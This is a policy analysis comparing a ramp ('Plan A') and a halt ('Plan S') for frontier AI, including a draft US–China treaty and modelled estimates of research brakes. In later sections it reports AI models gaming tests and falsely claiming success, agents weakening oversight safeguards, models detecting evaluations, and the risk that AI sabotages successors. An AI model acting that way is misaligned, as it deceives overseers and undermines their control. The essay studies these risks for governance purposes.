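The agreement has an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which employs the experts. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto any of the technical body's decisions. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

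The technical body tests new models to see how much capability a given amount of computation produces. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. Neither country can raise the limit without the other, so the ban continues by default. But the rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. If algorithms improve despite the research ban, the Council has to lower the training limit to keep capabilities where they are, and a single veto can block that. To keep AI capabilities from advancing, the United States and China would have to agree repeatedly, though probably on simpler questions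 than a ramp would raise.

### The answer to violations

A country that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, which the other side must give within five days. It can also ask the Council to order an inspection at short notice. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centers by military force.

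The draft makes force a last resort except in emergencies. A country that uses force must act in proportion to the threat, limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the danger is over. It can't use the ban as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. These rules also apply to attacks on countries that never signed, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

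The procedure works best against smaller countries. Because the Council needs consensus and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in the United States. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and act alone. A single country may take Protective Actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence, and the Council reviews them afterward. Between two nuclear powers, this could mean that one bombs the other's data centers and expects the other to accept that the attack was lawful. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, but doing so does little to make it believable that either government would carry it out.

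Any country may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries may still act against it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

### Being able to stop and deciding to stop

Few governments would sign all this today, but they could prepare the means to halt AI while companies went on training new models. MIRI's earlier research agenda, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), separates the "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI everywhere, from the "Halt", which is the decision to use them. To build the switch, governments would need to locate chips, learn to monitor them, settle who has the authority to order a shutdown and plan for emergencies.

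The distinction lets people who disagree about the danger cooperate. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably be safe may still want governments to be able to shut down an escaped AI or a terrorist group's AI project. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" took a similar position.

MIRI describes how the United States and China might work up to a binding ban. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. Next, they would set up secure lines of communication and warn each other about large training runs. They would then test ways to verify limits while negotiating those limits, and would adopt the binding ban only after that.

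Governments may build the switch and use it too late. Barnett and Scher ask how easily it should be triggered, since false alarms are expensive and missing a real danger could be fatal, but they leave the answer to further research. The switch could also become useless, for example if a company let anyone download a model that could automate AI research. Governments could then no longer stop that research by shutting down a few known projects. Scher and colleagues oppose a plan to wait and pause later because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and more chips spread around the world with each year of delay.

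### Months, years or decades

A halt could be a stopgap lasting months, or perhaps a year or two. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might pause first and use its lead to negotiate with other countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expected the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That may be long enough to install monitoring equipment and write better rules, which is also the purpose of Plan A's opening year, but it is very little time for solving alignment.

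The AI Futures Project is more sympathetic to a version of Plan S that halts progress for at least three to five years. Developers would then advance to top-expert-level AI and eventually to superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A. In the launch discussion, someone on the project's side argued that even if the ban were very unlikely to fail, it should probably end within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

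MIRI proposes a longer halt, which it expects may need to last for decades. Its draft agreement has no expiry date. Barnett and Scher write that the halt should last as long as necessary, even if that means centuries.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They therefore want an agreement that can last for a long time, because leaders can end it early if alignment turns out to be easy. This argument depends on the agreement surviving, and Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project get to superintelligence first and abandoning the ban to build it themselves.

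The authors also think the world needs time to deal with problems that would remain even if alignment were easy, including mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power in the hands of whoever controls it. Solving these problems could take years and doesn't depend on any discovery in AI research.

Supporters of a ramp reply that AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues agree that this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first AI systems able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the hardest problems quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the AI was honestly trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of it even if it wasn't. Plan A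 relies on the second during its long hold. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, though they only outline their reasons and refer readers to longer debates elsewhere. This disagreement is the main reason the two sides differ on whether the safety research should be finished with AI's help or before AI that capable is built.

### When development could resume

MIRI doesn't want to ban superintelligence forever. The last stage in its draft's sequence is to build it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

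- an alignment field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, globally monitored project that would carry development forward with caution

They add that leaders may also want progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement from October 2025 that set a similar test. Fortune (2025) reported that they asked AI companies to stop pursuing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in".

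The treaty text contains none of these conditions. Legally, development would resume when the United States and China agreed to raise the limits and amend the first article, which bans superintelligence. They could do this without a scientific consensus, or refuse even after one had formed. The proposed conditions also do not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or how many dissenting experts would prevent one.

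It is also unclear how researchers could build the required record. During the ban, they could test their methods only on existing models and small or narrow new ones. Methods that worked on these models might not work on a much more capable AI, which could recognize a test or hide its aims in ways that older models can't. Barnett and Scher allow for an exception in which a highly secure international project cautiously develops more advanced AI while everyone else remains under the ban, but they don't specify what would make that safe enough. If governments approved such a project, the people inside it would face many of the same decisions as regulators during a ramp.

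MIRI also hopes that people might become intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves, without having to trust an AI to do it. The draft agreement doesn't mention this, but Barnett and Scher include enhancing human intelligence among the questions to study during a long moratorium. They list it with whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, and with new kinds of AI that might be easier to make safe. At least one supporter of Plan A also likes the idea of enhancing human intelligence, and would turn to it if confined AI systems failed to produce the safety research the plan needs.

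## How much do particular brakes slow automated AI research?

Plan A and Plan S each combine many rules, but a government can also impose a single restriction, and a company can adopt one voluntarily, as Anthropic did twice in November 2026. Each of these brakes limits something research needs, such as chips, help from the newest models or permission to start a training run. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay four of these brakes would cause.

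| Brake | Main assumption | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | All other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research | Stays in force throughout the intelligence explosion | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | | Top-expert-level AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
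| | | Top-expert-level AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on research compute | Starts in January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so all of these figures are model outputs. The figures for the training delay and the waits are medians, with very wide distributions for the longer wait, and the figure for the cap is a rough estimate. Even so, the gap between a few days and a year is too large to be an artifact of the modeling. It exists because the brakes differ in how much research they leave untouched.

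### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has adopted the two weakest brakes in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

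Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both could be right, because a model that comes out six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the research behind later models has hardly slowed.

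The effect is small because Anthropic stopped only pretraining. Its researchers and AI agents can still run experiments and improve existing models through post-training. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they discovered in the meantime, so the new model should be better than one started in November. The company mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given its researchers. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

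In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a sham. Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was a real delay without knowing the original schedule.

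A careful company may also regain some of the time it gives up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevents such setbacks, it might not slow a company down at all. Companies would then lose little by adopting the brake, but the brake would also gain little time before AI becomes dangerous. The six weeks could still be worthwhile because they would let Anthropic improve security before the new weights exist rather than after.

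### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which AI systems can do research. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could finish and test a new model, but for the first 60 to 90 days it couldn't use that model to make future models more capable. The rule would cover models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. In Anthropic's own experiment, the wait is 14 days after each model that "advances the frontier".

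In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can continue their work during the wait with the best AI model that has already completed its own, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

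The total delay is longer than the wait itself because the losses accumulate. With a wait of L days, AI research always moves at the pace that the newest model would have allowed L days earlier. This costs nothing while the pace is constant. But whenever better AI speeds up research, the benefit arrives late, which makes the next model late as well. Adding up these losses gives a rough formula:

delay ≈ L × ln(final pace ÷ starting pace)

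If research becomes seven times as fast on the way to top-expert-level AI, the delay is the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of 7, about 1.95. A 14-day wait then delays that level of AI by about 27 days, and a 60-day wait by about 117. Both figures are close to Lifland's estimates.

In an essay that Gould and Bostock quote, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With a sevenfold speedup, gaining even one extra year would require a wait of more than six months. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposal wouldn't gain the time Amodei wants. The proposed agency could extend the wait, but would have to make it several times longer.

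A waiting period is more useful if progress turns out to be faster than the model predicts. If each new AI could design and train a much better successor within a week, there could be about fifty generations in a year without a wait, but only five or six with a 60-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect when AI improves slowly, but greatly slows the fastest explosions, which are the hardest for people to control.

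How much the rule slows research depends largely on which models have to wait. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only large jumps, a company might advance in steps too small to trigger it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps would add up.

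In this version, the wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a short code that identifies the model's exact weights. It lasts 10 days at first and could rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. These include problems that appear only when many AI systems work together or when a task takes a long time. The developer may keep training the model during the wait. Banning further training would cause more delay, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused.

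### Research with older models

Another option in *How to pace the US frontier* is a much longer wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The effect would be immediate, since researchers would have to go back to older AI assistants. The rough formula is unreliable for such a long wait and tends to overestimate the delay, but the delay would probably still be closer to a year than to a few months.

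The rule is also meant to guard against an AI that helps to build its successor, since it might sabotage the work or try to give the successor its own aims. Nine months would give developers time to study a model before it had that chance. This would delay the risk but not remove it, because models that can do these things would eventually be old enough to use.

Regulators could also ban AI research from using models above a fixed capability level. Companies could still train and sell better models, but couldn't use them to help build the next ones. Even a strict version of this freeze allows progress, because human researchers and the permitted AI systems can keep finding better algorithms, and companies can use more chips.

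These rules also have to specify who must wait. If a rule applies only inside the company that built the model, customers can use the model before the company's own researchers can, and some of those customers may be doing AI research too. A rule that covers everyone would prevent this, but it would also delay access for people who want new models for ordinary work.

### Caps and minimum shares

A cap on research compute limits chips instead of models. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Another 4% goes to research that hardly affects capabilities, such as some safety work, and 4% to monitoring for misuse. If a cap cuts capability research to 19%, customers get 51% of the computing power, and the other two uses get 11% each. The company can sell more AI and do almost three times as much safety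 research without switching off any chips.

To prevent companies from relabeling capabilities work as safety work, Larsen and Dean count all work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, data preparation, training, running AI agents that help with any of these, and the computing power used to serve customers if the company later trains on the results. A cap protects some kinds of safety research more than others. Researchers who study a model's hidden aims could get more chips, while those developing a training method that improves both honesty and skill would compete with all other capped work for computing power.

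The August proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* sets minimum shares instead. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would be left for everything else, including unpublished research on capabilities. For the 25%, auditors would only check that the company had published its code and results, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company has little reason to use that share for capabilities research if its competitors can read the results.

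Regulators would also measure how fast capabilities were rising, using tests that companies couldn't prepare for, and adjust the shares as needed. They might need to do this often, because a fixed percentage allows more research compute as a company adds chips. If a company cuts research from 64% to 15% of its compute, its research compute drops by a factor of a little over four. Once its total number of chips has grown by the same factor, its researchers have as much computing power as before the cap.

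### From fewer chips to slower progress

Larsen's estimate that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower comes from a model of how chips and software combine. The model is a little more complicated than multiplying total training compute by software gains. That simpler formula understates the effect of a cut in chips because it applies each new algorithm to all past training, though a discovery can't improve a model finished years ago. Dividing past training compute by ten would overstate the effect, because a company keeps the models it has already trained.

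The AI Futures Project's version values each training operation by the software available at the time. Let E stand for the total training so far, adjusted for software quality, which serves as the measure of capability. T is the computing power that goes into training each year, and S is the amount of useful training that each operation provides. E then grows by T × S a year, so its relative growth rate is

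g = T × S ÷ E

A tenfold cut in T immediately makes g ten times smaller. But g then partly recovers, because researchers keep improving S while E now grows very slowly. It stops rising when capability and software improve at the same rate.

How much smaller depends on the search for better software, which also needs chips. In the model, software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β, where β describes how quickly new discoveries become harder. Suppose the tenfold cut in chips reduces research effort by a factor r. The lasting slowdown is then

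N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If discoveries hardly get harder, β is close to zero and the slowdown is just r. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. This rate matters because a company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has to make discoveries that its unrestricted rival could leave for later.

Parrack's estimate gives a rough idea of r: a US company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally capable. If the same relation holds for larger differences, cutting computing power to a tenth would make research about 3.3 times slower. With r at 3.3 and β at 1 (an illustrative value), the formula gives a slowdown of 5.7 for overall progress, which is considerably more than the slowdown in research.

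The project's simulations give a median slowdown of a factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. At the median, an explosion that would otherwise take one year would take about six. This assumes that the company gets no new chips in either case. The result doesn't depend much on when the cut happens. With the other assumptions at their median values, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is at the time. For a cut two years before AI can automate coding, the median is about five.

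The estimate depends most on the assumption about how fast software is improving today. If software improves quickly for a given growth in chips and labor, discoveries must be getting harder only slowly, so β is low and a cut has less effect. The current rate is hard to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows. The next most important assumption is how strongly research depends on chips for experiments, which the project estimated by polling AI researchers. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, but developers sometimes have to restart from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips. A tenfold cut might therefore slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

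A 15% cap is milder than a tenfold cut. For a company that starts at 64%, the same relation implies that the cap would slow research by a factor of about three. If the minimum shares in the August proposal really left only 5% for capability research, the factor would be about seven. The delay in years also depends on how long the explosion would otherwise last and how many chips the company adds under the limit, which is partly why Larsen and Dean expect the cap to add only about one year.

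### If chips are the only bottleneck

Another model leads to different conclusions about which brakes work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. The computing power OpenAI used for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

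Whitfill and colleagues assume that only the supply of chips for experiments limits the search for better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because better AI can't speed up research without more chips. Their equations imply that if computing power grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast.

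They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend suggests. It would reach 80% seven years later than the trend suggests. These delays occur because computing power grows slowly for many years.

In this model, a single cut in research compute instead sets a company back to an earlier point on the same path, and the company then continues at its old pace. The trends in the paper imply that computing power grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A tenfold cut would therefore delay the company by about two years, however fast AI was improving at the time, and a cut from 64% to 15% would delay it by about 15 months. The 15-month delay is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, even though an intelligence explosion is possible in only one of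 the two models.

The two models give completely different results for waiting periods. If AI labor doesn't speed up research, it doesn't matter whether researchers use the newest AI model or one that is nine months old, and a wait achieves nothing. A cap on chips causes a delay in both models, so it is a safer choice for a government that doesn't know which is right. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, though, a wait isn't needed to prevent an explosion.

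The evidence for their assumption is limited. They tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. After they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks, a single relation between computing power and task length explained about 91% of the remaining variation. This supports the idea that larger training runs produce AI that can do longer tasks, but it doesn't show whether more AI labor helps find better algorithms, which is the main question about an intelligence explosion.

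METR's findings at Anthropic count against the assumption, because growth in training compute didn't explain the faster progress there. But if Tadepalli is right that extra chips for experiments caused much of the change, a model based on chips could still explain a good part of it. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop being accurate once a software-driven explosion began.

The AI Futures Project also leans slightly toward caps, for a different reason. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, writing on LessWrong as elifland and romeo (2026), consider a cap about as good as a rule restricting researchers to older models, or a little better. A cap slows research immediately, while more of the rule's benefit comes later. They would combine the two if politics allowed it, and otherwise choose whichever governments were more likely to adopt.

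### A temporary ban on all capability work

The strongest and simplest brake in *How to pace the US frontier* is a US government ban on companies improving their frontier models, including the ones they use only internally. The government could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Taken literally, that would also stop safety experiments on the companies' own chips, whereas a cap would give those experiments more computing power. The paper proposes the ban as a stopgap, to be skipped if dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away.

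Each month of a ban on capability work delays new models by about a month, but it's harder to estimate how much of that delay remains after the ban ends, because an overhang of chips and untried methods can build up in the meantime. If Whitfill and colleagues' equations are right, algorithms catch up with the level the available chips can support, and half of the gap closes within months. A company that kept buying chips during a one-year ban could make up most of the lost year soon afterward.

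The delay would last longer if AI labor matters to research, since a ban also postpones the models that would have done the next round of it, but the extra chips would still make the restart faster. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that a pause that ends before the most important period for safety work might not add any time to that period, and might even shorten it. It argues instead for a brake that regulators can adjust, such as a tax with a variable rate or a cap that rises over time, because nobody knows exactly when the period will begin. Regulators could keep such a cap in place during an intelligence explosion and tighten it if AI improved faster than expected.

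## Which leaves more useful AI labor for safety research?

The main argument for a ramp over a stop is that a year of delay is worth more if safety researchers have better AI to help them. Someone on the AI Futures Project's side made this argument in the discussion of Plan A's launch. On this view, for a given length of delay, developers should keep raising capabilities as long as they are highly confident that it is safe. More capable AI can do more of the research, and it lets researchers study systems closer to the ones they fear. If the agreement collapsed after three years, a ramp would have produced much more work than a stop, because steadily improving AI would have been contributing throughout.

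### Five years of AI labor

Suppose AI does one unit of safety research in the first year of an agreement. If its labor doubles every year under a ramp, it does 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units in five years, compared with 5 if a stop freezes it at the first year's level. The doubling is only an illustration, but any steady growth would widen the gap each year.

The gap shrinks if some of the work needs people. Suppose half the time a project takes today goes into such work, perhaps choosing the question or judging what an experiment showed. Unlimited AI labor would finish the other half instantly, but that only doubles the pace. In general, if people have to do a share h of the work and AI does the rest S times as fast as before, then

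pace = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ S)

With AI labor doubling every year, five years of the ramp produce these totals, where one unit is what people and AI together get done in a year at the starting pace:

| Share of the work that needs people | Research done in five years of the ramp |
|---|---|
| None | 31 units |
| 10% | 17 units |
| 50% | 7.6 units |

A stop produces one unit a year, so the right-hand column also gives the number of years a stop would need to catch up with the ramp. If half the work needs people, an eight-year stop does slightly more research than a five-year ramp. In that case, the stop never has to last more than twice as long as the ramp, however capable AI becomes. If only a tenth of the work needs people, the stop needs 17 years to catch up. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, so how much the lost labor matters depends partly on whether a halt could last that long.

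The human share can also change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks AI is worst at will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. But a more capable AI can take over some of those tasks, so a ramp may reduce h as well as raise S. Top-expert-level AI could, by definition, do nearly all of the research, leaving people mainly to check its work.

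### What a stop would keep

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would return alignment research to the conditions it faced before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments, and in Belrose's view they achieved very little. One reply was that the failure of the older approach doesn't show that the newer one works, since training a chatbot to behave nicely may leave its aims unchanged.

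Unlike researchers before GPT-3, those working during a stop that began in late 2026 would have models that sometimes deceive people and can do a good part of the research themselves. But a weaker form of Belrose's point still holds. If the most dangerous faults appear only in more capable AI, researchers in a long stop would again be theorizing about systems they couldn't examine.

The most detailed figures on what existing models can do come from a report that OpenAI published on November 18, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Between August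 and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

A stop in March would therefore have left researchers with agents that succeeded half as often at the shorter tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Its September report also found that agents still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

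OpenAI's researchers value this labor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Agent use, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

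These figures cover all of OpenAI's research, and there is less evidence on safety research alone. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, each of which tried to train one known fault, such as deception or flattering users, out of a model. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and only one attempt. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. Fixed tests measured whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge the quality of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 already exists, so this kind of work could continue during a stop.

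A stop also wouldn't freeze the number of AI copies doing research, because Plan S lets factories keep making chips. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If the chips available for safety research doubled only once a year, five years of a stop would provide 31 units of labor from copies of existing models. Chips would also increase under a ramp, so its advantage would be that each copy is more capable. Extra copies are a fair substitute for a better model when people can recognize a good answer, because people can run a hundred attempts and keep the best one. Extra copies help much less when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

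A stop would immediately free up many chips. At the company in Larsen and Dean's example, research that hardly affects capabilities, such as some safety work, would have 17 times as much computing power if it took over all the chips used for capability research.

Companies wouldn't move the chips to safety research on their own, however. In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking skills, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure environments. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it studied fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. A government that wanted the chips used for safety would have to require it or pay for it. Companies can also move people to safety work. EconoTimes reports that the number of workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between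 January and September, partly because the company hired and reassigned staff.

### The work that is hard to check

One critic in the launch discussion doubts that a ramp would bring a solution much closer, because the things AI does well, or will soon do well, aren't what limits alignment research. The critic was speaking from experience and gave no data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a more detailed reason for doubt. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, and on some of them human judgment is reliably wrong.

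One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a dangerous AI. Researchers can't put an AI in a position to seize power and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much they can conclude from the results.

Another is combining the evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the danger is one in ten. Copies of one model have the same training and may miss the same dangers, so a million of them can produce a large body of research that is much weaker than it looks.

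AI can produce misleading work without having a secret plan. Bowkis and colleagues expect its mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and AI may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't know to look for. Current models already oversell their work. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts at such tasks.

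An error in alignment research might come to light only after people have put a misaligned AI to work, whereas in most sciences later research eventually exposes it. This lowers the value of AI labor during both a ramp and a stop, since existing models make such errors too, but it is more serious during a ramp, when people have to act on the results at every step. During a stop, people could spend years rechecking a result before using it to approve a more capable model.

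They would still need a way to get reliable work from AI on questions they can't judge well. Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible approaches. Developers could train AI on checkable tasks and hope that its reliability carries over, or they could break a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready, and there is no good way yet to deal with shared errors in the second. Researchers could work on both during a stop, though only with existing models.

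The amount of material to check is a problem too. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, around 10,000 times as much as a thousand people could read if they did nothing else. People would have to rely on summaries by other AI systems, and they would need some reason to trust those summaries too.

Lermen also argues that automation favors capability work because capabilities are easier to score. A model can't fake a high score on a hard mathematics test. On one set of programming problems, the best models went from solving about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty is harder to measure because a model can fake good behavior when it notices a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal reasoning found signs of this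 awareness in 29%.

This is a strong argument against an uncontrolled race, where most of the new labor could go into making AI more capable. It is weaker against a ramp that limits research compute, because the limits can hold back capability work while safety work grows. But safety research may gain less from each step up in capability than a general measure of AI labor suggests, so the 31 units in the example may overstate how much a ramp would help safety research.

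An AI that could do the hard parts of alignment research might also be too dangerous to trust with them. To judge whether another AI is honest, it would have to understand how AI can deceive people and how people try to detect deception, and it could use that knowledge to mislead them. Agents can undermine oversight well before they are that capable. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

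Plan A would confine the AI and use only work that people can check. Confinement can prevent an AI from escaping, but it doesn't prevent people from believing a wrong conclusion. The most useful work from an AI they don't trust would therefore be mainly crisp tasks with checkable results, where existing models are already improving quickly. Plan A hopes that researchers can turn much of alignment into mathematics. If they can, the restriction excludes little useful work, because people can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. But if the decisive questions remain matters of judgment, much of the extra labor will be hard to use until people have some other reason to trust it.

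### The most valuable time

Felipe Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that "critical windows" are much more valuable for safety work than other periods. These windows come just before AI becomes dangerous, when preparation does the most good. For alignment, this is when AI's help and experiments on AI are both most useful.

A freeze that comes too early adds research time before the window opens. If a month of research inside the window is worth four months before it, a one-year early freeze is worth only three extra months in the window. It also prevents people from learning where the window is, because they have to watch capabilities rise to find it.

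Staying at one capability level for too long is also wasteful. Once researchers have learned most of what they can from one generation of AI, they need a more capable one to make further progress. This is another reason Calero prefers an adjustable brake. The best policy might include a pause, but only after AI had moved slowly into the window.

Calero names several conditions under which a pause would still be right:

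- the harm comes suddenly at some level of capability
- safety work becomes only slightly more valuable as AI approaches that level
- nothing gives reliable warning of where that level is
- the necessary preparation takes so long that merely slowing down won't allow enough time

MIRI accepts much of this list, including the lack of reliable warning and the possible need for decades of preparation. If MIRI is right, Calero's own reasoning supports a stop. A ramp is better only if the value of safety work rises steeply before the danger does and regulators notice in time.

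The objection to an early freeze was also stronger when AI could do less. Calero's example is the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 could do very little research alone, whereas a freeze in late 2026 would preserve agents that complete almost half of the shorter tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. Such a freeze might already fall inside the window, though Calero warns that people may not be able to tell even then. The dispute over how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research suggests the warning is justified.

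### Whose chips safety research gets

More AI labor for safety requires chips that a company would otherwise use for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take those chips from its customers or from its own capability research. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. It goes from AI that can automate coding to top-expert-level AI in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that time.

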